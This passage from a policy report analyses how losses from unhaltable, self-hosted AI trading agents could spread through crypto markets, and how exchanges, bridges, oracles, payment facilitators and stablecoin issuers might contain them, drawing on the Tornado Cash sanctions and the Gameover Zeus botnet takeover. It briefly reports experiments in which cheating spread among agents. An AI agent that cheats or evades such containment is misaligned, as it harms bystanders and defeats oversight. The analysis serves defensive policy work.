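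The trading blockchain dYdX stopped for about eight hours. According to dYdX's *October 2025* (2025), a software fault made one pool of money appear to have a negative balance, which set off an automatic safeguard. Trading, liquidations and price updates all stopped. Independent validators had to install a fix before the chain could restart, and it briefly used old prices when it did. The halt postponed liquidations, but it also prevented customers from closing their positions while prices moved elsewhere.

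The prices a system relies on can matter as much as whether it stays open. USDe, a token meant to be worth a dollar, fell to about 67 cents on Binance but stayed at 99 cents on Curve, a set of trading contracts. Many Binance customers had used USDe as collateral, and the fall led the exchange to liquidate some of their positions. Binance paid about $283 million in compensation for this token and two others. Its *Statement on Recent Market Volatility and Latest Developments in User Protection Measures* says the wider market reached its low at 21:20, before the tokens fell severely after 21:36. If those times are right, the tokens' falls didn't start the crash.

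Aave, by contrast, had fixed USDe's value to that of another dollar token. Dune, a blockchain data company, says this prevented massive unnecessary liquidations. The automatic system therefore sold less of this collateral than it would have at Binance's price. But if USDe had really lost a third of its value, the fixed price would have hidden losses that Aave's lenders might have had to bear.

### Measures of size that mislead

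The easiest ways to measure the remainder can give the wrong impression of how much it matters.

The number of agents is a useful measure in the contact model only if they all have about the same number of contacts. One agent whose messages are read by thousands of others could matter more than thousands of agents whose messages nobody reads. Copies of one model also matter more than a varied group of the same size, because they are more likely to sell at the same time.

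**Transactions** are an even poorer measure. Most arbitrage attempts on Base fail and don't move prices, while liquidating one large loan could move a price a lot.

Trading volume can overstate the pressure on prices. An arbitrage bot that buys $10 million of ether in one place and sells it in another adds $20 million to volume but leaves the overall price about the same. Volume can also understate the risk, since a holder with $10 million who hasn't traded all year might still sell everything in a panic.

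**Borrowed money** is more informative because it can force a sale. An agent that invests $10 million of its own never has to sell, whereas one that holds a $10 million position with a $1 million deposit faces liquidation after a fall of about 9 percent. But total borrowing is too broad. On 10 October, futures positions were worth about $146 billion, and Amberdata counted $8.3 billion in forced sales, less than 6 percent of that. The measure that matters is how much selling becomes compulsory between the current price and the lowest price the market reaches. Garcia Seuma identifies this as the one measure the study couldn't test on earlier crashes.

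An agent's position in the network can make it important even if it holds no money, for example if it supplies prices to lending contracts. Caccioli reports that networks with a few highly connected banks survive random failures better but are more fragile when one of those banks fails. *Resilience to Contagion in Financial Networks* (2011) found that networks with the same average number of connections can amplify shocks very differently, so the average alone doesn't show how fragile a network is. Counting each participant's connections can also mislead, because a well-connected participant with plenty of capital may absorb losses that would otherwise spread.

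### Whether the remainder is too small to matter

One argument that the remainder is too small to keep a cascade going is that self-hosted agents probably spend about $200 a day through x402. At that rate, they would take about 44,000 years to spend what exchanges liquidated in the worst minute of 10 October. They also mostly buy small services, and customers of a translation service don't have to sell anything when it stops working.

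The evidence on contagion is also somewhat reassuring. Loans between banks usually spread few failures, and the measured gain on Hyperliquid was far below 1. Ved calls the October crash "a stress event rather than a systemic failure", even though it involved billions of dollars. An agent that can't be halted might also buy rather than sell. When a market has a tenth of its usual depth, a purchase supports the price ten times as much as usual, so the remainder could help end a cascade.

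The counterargument is that spending on services is the wrong measure, because an agent can hold a large borrowed position without buying anything through x402. If a hundred agents each deposited $100,000 and took positions ten times as large, they could be forced to sell $100 million. Caccioli describes models in which banks that sell early to limit their losses make the system less stable than if they had waited, because each sale lowers the price for the others. Agents with strict instructions to avoid losses might worsen a sell-off in the same way.

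The amount of money needed to move prices also depends on timing. At 21:27 on 10 October, the offers to buy bitcoin futures within half a percent of the price came to only about $170,000 across seven exchanges. The $114,072 in the Spore.fun agent's wallet would have been enough to use up two-thirds of them, so for a minute or two, one agent could have moved the price of bitcoin. The effect would probably have been brief, since prices had already passed their low and there were more offers at lower prices, but any liquidations it caused would have been permanent.

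At present, the first case is much stronger for agents that sell services. For agents that trade with borrowed money, nobody has published the figures that would settle the question. Lending contracts record every loan publicly, so a researcher could add up how much collateral a 10 percent fall in prices would put up for sale. But the records don't show which loans belong to AI agents, or where the agents' models run.

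## Containing a cascade by cutting connections

It would be very hard to halt the right agents during a crisis, because nobody can tell which loans belong to AI agents. Another approach is to leave the agents that nobody can halt running and cut the connections through which they exchange money, data or goods with the rest of the economy. They could still trade with each other, but fewer of their losses would reach anyone else.

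### The interfaces and who controls them

The speeds in the table are rough estimates, counted from the moment someone decides to act.

| Interface | Who controls it | How fast it can close | What would still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanges | Each exchange | Minutes | Trades on other exchanges or between individuals |
| Bridges between blockchains | The bridge's operators, if its contract has a pause | Minutes | Transfers over bridges that nobody can pause |
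| Price feeds | The company or group that publishes the prices | Minutes | Prices from a rival feed |
| x402 facilitators | Each facilitator | Seconds | Payments that buyers or sellers submit themselves |
| Stablecoin freezes and redemption | The issuer | Under an hour in the best recent case | Ether, bitcoin and other money without an issuer |
| Websites that sell to agents | The seller or its web host | Seconds | Agents that look like ordinary visitors |

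A bridge usually locks a token on one blockchain and issues a copy on another. Closing it keeps a sell-off on one network from draining the other, but people who hold the copies can't exchange them for the originals until it reopens.

Price feeds can spread a cascade without moving any money. Lending contracts get their prices from these feeds, which are a kind of oracle. If a feed copies its price from a market where unhaltable agents are dumping a token, the contract will liquidate borrowers who never dealt with an agent. The feed's operator can prevent this by leaving that market out. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* suggests that oracles could also refuse requests that carry a high risk of abuse, if they can see the contract that would use the answer. However, they would refuse some legitimate requests by mistake, and someone could set up a rogue feed that accepts every request.

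A stablecoin freeze can come too late, because it is itself a transaction that has to get into a block. In *Ordering Power is Sanctioning Power*, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2026) found that at least 7.3 percent of the addresses Tether froze on Ethereum up to August 2025, and 18.7 percent of those Circle froze, were already empty when the freeze took effect.

### Why a few well-connected points matter most

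Suppose 9,990 agents have two trading partners each and ten exchanges have 1,000 each, all connected at random, and losses can pass along any connection. The exchanges have a third of all connection ends, so following a connection leads to an exchange about one time in three, and from there to 999 other connections. Otherwise it leads to an agent with only one other partner. On average, a connection leads to about 334 more.

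This average works like R in the contact model, so losses can keep spreading if it is above 1. Bringing it below 1 by removing participants at random would require removing more than 99.7 percent of them. Removing only the ten exchanges lowers it to 0.67, because an agent's one other connection then leads to a remaining participant only two-thirds of the time.

Real exchanges may absorb losses instead of passing them on, in which case removing those exchanges achieves less. Agents can also find new partners. If every agent in the example replaced the connections it had lost, the average would return to 1, the point at which losses can start to spread again.

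Agent payments are similarly concentrated. Fifteen facilitators handle nearly all x402 transactions, and those payments would stop if all fifteen refused service. Few people would notice the loss of fifteen sellers chosen at random. But Wang and colleagues recommend that sellers keep a fallback facilitator or run their own in case one is faulty, and sellers who do so would also be harder to cut off.

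### How much a cut could save

Suppose the remainder loses $10 million an hour for 12 hours, and 30 percent of each loss crosses an interface and falls on someone else. If no one cuts the connections, $36 million in losses crosses. Suppose instead that the companies that control the interfaces close them after two hours and block 90 percent of what would have crossed.

money crossing = hourly loss × share crossing × (hours before the cut + hours after it × share still getting through)

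This gives $10 million × 0.3 × (2 + 10 × 0.1), or $9 million. Two-thirds of that crosses before the cut, and each further hour of delay adds $2.7 million.

Blocking 90 percent is optimistic, judging by the theft from Binance in October 2026. Novaknown reports that the thieves took most of the money in about 20 minutes. Issuers then blocked about $2.4 billion within roughly an hour, according to EconoTimes' *Tether and Circle Froze About $2.4 Billion in Binance Theft Funds* (2026). A week later, only 44 percent of the $6.43 billion stolen had been frozen, according to an estimate by the analytics company Elliptic, cited by Basis Desk. Much of the rest was in ether and bitcoin. The 44 percent figure is a useful second case, although freezing stolen money isn't the same as blocking a flow of losses.

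| Delay before the cut | Crosses if the cut blocks 90% | Crosses if it blocks 44% |
|---|---|---|
| None | $3.6 million | $20.2 million |
| 1 hour | $6.3 million | $21.5 million |
| 2 hours | $9.0 million | $22.8 million |
| 4 hours | $14.4 million | $25.4 million |
| 6 hours | $19.8 million | $28.1 million |
| No cut | $36.0 million | $36.0 million |

A leaky cut saves much less, and acting sooner helps it less too.

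The example also assumes steady losses, so it may understate how much delay adds to them. In the crash of 10 October 2025, about 70 percent of the liquidations that Amberdata counted over 14 hours came in the first 40 minutes. If 70 percent of the $36 million crossed that quickly and the rest followed evenly, a 90 percent cut after two hours would still let through about $27 million. To hold the total near $9 million, the cut would have to come within about ten minutes.

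None of this reduces the losses inside the remainder. They could even grow, because a cut, like a halt, also keeps out buyers.

### Sanctions on Tornado Cash

The US sanctions on Tornado Cash tested whether cutting connections works against software that nobody can change or switch off. Users of Tornado Cash deposit a fixed amount of ether or another coin in one of its smart contracts. They later withdraw the same amount to a new address, using a cryptographic proof that they made a deposit but not which one. The US Treasury alleged that the service had helped launder more than $7 billion, and put it on the sanctions list on 8 August 2022.

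Bitquery's *Tornado Cash is coming back?* covers every deposit on Ethereum from December 2019 to August 2026. The amounts in the table are for the four pools that hold ether.

| Quarter | Deposits | Ether deposited | Ether held at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to June 2022, before the sanctions | 22,498 | 609,614 | 213,623 |
| October to December 2022 | 3,004 | 63,200 | 100,862 |
| January to March 2025, when they ended | 4,398 | 61,573 | 146,048 |
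| October to December 2025 | 17,488 | 323,238 | 316,375 |
| April to June 2026 | 13,260 | 174,869 | 232,024 |

Deposits fell by about 90 percent within two months. Other studies measured falls of different sizes:

- Blockworks' *OFAC Sanctions’ Impact on Crypto Crime a Mixed Bag, Chainalysis Finds* reports that 68 percent less money came in over the first 30 days.
- Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating Decentralized Systems*, a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found about 72 percent fewer transactions.
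- Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone (2025), in *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools*, found a drop of more than 90 percent within a month on each of three blockchains.

The contracts kept accepting deposits and paying out withdrawals throughout, but people supporting them stopped. The main website went offline, and police in Amsterdam arrested a developer within days. Many users relied on relayers, middlemen who submit a withdrawal and pay its network fee, because a new address has no ether to pay with. Three of the largest relayers processed their last transactions within days of the announcement, and seven of the ten largest never returned.

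Brownworth and colleagues found that users reacted most strongly to the Treasury's sanctions on Tornado Cash, followed by block builders and then validators. After a court ruled in the Treasury's favour in August 2023, some large builders began leaving out Tornado Cash transactions. Two builders then produced more than half of the blocks that still included them. Cutting connections is therefore most likely to work at exchanges and websites, close to the user, although Tornado Cash transactions would have faced long delays if those two builders had also refused them.

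Most of the people who stopped using Tornado Cash under the sanctions were not the Treasury's targets. *Crypto privacy after sanctions* (Wu and Bear, 2026) cites an estimate that about 70 percent of the money passing through the service before the sanctions was not illicit. Under the sanctions, the share of depositors whose money came from an ordinary exchange fell from 14 percent to under 3 percent. The paper also cites a study that found attackers still used Tornado Cash in 78 percent of Ethereum security incidents up to mid-2025.

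The Treasury lifted the sanctions on 21 March 2025. Cristodaro and colleagues saw no clear recovery by 19 June, but Bitquery found 69 percent more deposits in April than in March and more than twice as many wallets. Bitquery's account is more convincing because its data run 14 months longer and show that the growth continued. A doubling from such a low level would also be easy to miss on a chart that includes the earlier peak. July 2026 was the busiest month on record, with 11,419 deposits, although about two-thirds were for the smallest amount, 0.1 ether.

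A third fewer people now use Tornado Cash than before the sanctions, and the hundred largest depositors provide 42 percent of the ether, up from 24 percent.

The main limitation of the sanctions in a cascade is that they worked by making people afraid of prosecution. That fear might lead the owner of a self-hosted agent to switch it off, but an agent without an owner would keep using the contracts. The sanctions also took weeks to have their full effect.

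### The takeover of the Gameover Zeus botnet

Gameover Zeus, a botnet that criminals used to steal bank passwords, appeared in 2011. Its hijacked machines passed instructions directly to each other, so police had no central server to seize. The Justice Department's *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against “Gameover Zeus” Botnet and “Cryptolocker” Ransomware* cites estimates of 500,000 to 1 million infected computers and more than $100 million in losses. The security company CrowdStrike counted over 2 million infected computers.

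On 30 May 2014, after months of preparation, American authorities and their partners cut three kinds of connection at once. CrowdStrike's *GameOver* (2014) describes the steps:

1. Each infected machine kept a list of other machines to contact. The defenders spread a list of their own through the network, which steered the machines away from the criminals.
2. A machine that lost contact with the others would try up to 1,000 new domain names a week, which a formula generated. The defenders worked out the formula and pointed the names at their own servers.
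3. They took the criminals' own servers offline, so that the criminals couldn't respond during the first few hours.

The first step was hard because, according to the Shadowserver Foundation's *Gameover Zeus Cryptolocker*, the network used digital signatures for its most important commands and automatically blocked machines that seemed to be tampering with it.

Six weeks later, all or nearly all of the active infected machines were in contact only with the defenders' server, according to the Justice Department's *Department of Justice Provides Update on Gameover Zeus and Cryptolocker Disruption*. But CRN's *DOJ* reports that the number of infected systems had fallen by only 31 percent, from 200,407 in early June to 137,863 on 7 July. The malicious program was still running on those machines, but it could no longer send stolen passwords to the criminals or receive new orders.

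The criminals started again with a new network. Dell SecureWorks' *Gameover Zeus Re-emerges Without Peer-to-Peer Capability* describes a new version of the program, found on 10 July, that had gone back to central servers and relied on a new formula for domain names. Help Net Security's *New Gameover Zeus variant steadily rebuilds downed botnet* reports that it contacted other researchers from 12,353 internet addresses over three weeks that month. The takeover therefore gained the defenders about six weeks before a much smaller successor appeared, and they still controlled the old network at that point.

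Authorities still use this method. *Global law enforcement operation targets AISURU, Kimwolf, JackSkid botnet operators* (Paganini, 2026) reports a court-authorised operation in March 2026 against the command servers of several botnets.

The Gameover Zeus case is encouraging because the defenders contained a peer-to-peer network without cleaning every machine. Self-hosted AI agents would be harder to contain in one respect, because they can use their own models to decide what to do, whereas the hijacked computers needed orders from a single gang. Cutting off an agent limits where its losses can spread but doesn't disable it.

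### What a cut does to everyone else

Closing an exchange or bridge traps the money of everyone who uses it. Freezing particular addresses does less damage, but it can still affect bystanders, like the businesses whose wallets Circle blocked in March 2026. Daodu warns that a wallet could be at risk if stolen funds ever reach it.

**Hedges and collateral.** A cut can also cause forced sales. Suppose a trader owns 100 ether at $2,000 each and has borrowed $120,000 against them from a lending contract, which will sell the ether if the loan exceeds 80 percent of the ether's value. As a hedge, the trader has also used an exchange to bet that the price of 100 ether will fall. If ether falls to $1,500, the loan reaches the limit, but the bet has gained $50,000, enough to repay a large part of it. If a cut has stopped withdrawals from the exchange, the trader can't use that money. The contract will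 sell the ether after any further fall, even though the trader has lost nothing overall.

Exchanges could reduce this harm by still allowing withdrawals sent directly to a lending contract to repay a loan. They would need to prepare the exception in advance, because nobody could sort thousands of withdrawals by hand during a crash.

When a route closes, trade moves to those still open. After the sanctions on Tornado Cash, many people switched to Railgun, a service that checks deposits against lists of suspicious addresses. Wu and Bear found that Railgun's share of privacy transactions on Ethereum rose from 13 percent in 2022 to 71 percent in 2025. Others moved to networks built on top of Ethereum, which had almost half of the activity by 2025. But some demand disappeared, since average daily transactions across all the Ethereum privacy services fell by 48 percent. On Solana, searchers similarly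 turned to private queues after Jito closed its public one.

In the $10 million example, suppose the cut blocks 90 percent for three hours, then only half once agents find other routes. The total that crosses rises from $9 million to $17.4 million. A cut is therefore more useful in a crisis that lasts an afternoon than in one that lasts a month.

**Harm without payment.** Closing exchanges and facilitators does not stop false reports, stolen data or bad habits that agents copy from each other. In Vaid's experiments, cheating spread through a shared record even though no money was involved. An internet cut-off would stop more of this, but it would do far more harm to everyone else.

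### Identifiers and blacklists for agents

A cut would harm fewer bystanders if companies could recognise which agents to refuse. In Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball proposes giving each agent a permanent identifier, like an American's Social Security number. If an agent works for a person, businesses could see who that person is. An agent without an owner would have its own identifier. A blacklist would shut agents that commit crimes out of the legitimate economy, and authorities could freeze their assets.

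Ball opposes banning ownerless agents, because a ban would deny them lawful work and push them towards crime. He would still restrict their actions in the physical world, such as buying houses or operating bulldozers.

He also considers attaching identifiers to a model or family of models, so that enough crimes by some copies would put every ownerless copy on the blacklist. This might encourage AI systems that help develop their successors to make those successors well-behaved. But it would be very crude for open models, since thousands of unrelated agents may run versions of Qwen.

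People would need identifiers too, which would reduce their privacy. If the bookseller's agent had to identify its owner at every purchase, sellers could combine their records into a detailed account of what the bookseller reads, buys and asks about. Ball wants to protect anonymous speech, and suggests that social media users could prove they are human without revealing who they are. He would not allow anonymous accounts to access large-scale cloud computing.

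A technique from existing privacy services might help limit the damage. Wu and Bear describe Privacy Pools, whose users can prove that their money came from a group of approved deposits without showing which deposit was theirs. An agent might similarly prove that it isn't on a blacklist without revealing its owner. Somebody would still have to keep the list, and users would have to trust them not to add innocent people.

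Identifiers would also do little to contain a cascade of lawful trades. The three indebted agents that sold their tokens had committed no crime, so they wouldn't be on a blacklist. A blacklisted agent might also use somebody else's identifier, with or without permission. Ball admits that nobody is close to building the system and doubts that the US government could lead the work. He thinks a private company or non-profit might have to build it, with government as a partner.

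### Who could order a coordinated cut

No single authority controls all six interfaces. The precedents relied on several kinds of power:

| Who acted | What they cut | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
| Tether and Circle | Stolen stablecoins | About 40 minutes after the main theft |
| Arbitrum's emergency council | Stolen assets on one network | Within a week |
| A US civil court | 16 wallets holding USDC | Unknown, because the order was sealed |
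| The US Treasury | Dealings with Tornado Cash | Most use stopped within two months |
| US courts and police in more than ten countries | Gameover Zeus | Months of preparation, then a coordinated takeover |

The fastest cuts were narrow and responded to theft, which is clearly illegal. Authorities would need a different legal basis to cut connections during a cascade of lawful sales, and without one, companies might hesitate to stop customers from moving their money.

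American courts have also limited what the Treasury can block. According to Venable's *A Legal Whirlwind Settles* (2025), a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury couldn't block Tornado Cash contracts that nobody owns or can change, because they aren't property. The court rejected a comparison with a vending machine, because a vending machine has an owner. Paul Hastings' *A Whirlwind of Change* adds that the court distinguished these contracts from ones that somebody can change, and didn't decide whether the Treasury could sanction Tornado Cash as an organisation. Exchanges, stablecoin issuers and most facilitators are companies, so the ruling doesn't prevent the Treasury from blocking their property.

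To cut connections within ten minutes, the companies would have to agree beforehand on who gives the order, which transfers to exempt and when to reopen. They could also make the cut automatic, for example by limiting withdrawals once prices fall by a set amount. An automatic cut would be faster but could start by mistake, as the safeguard on dYdX did.
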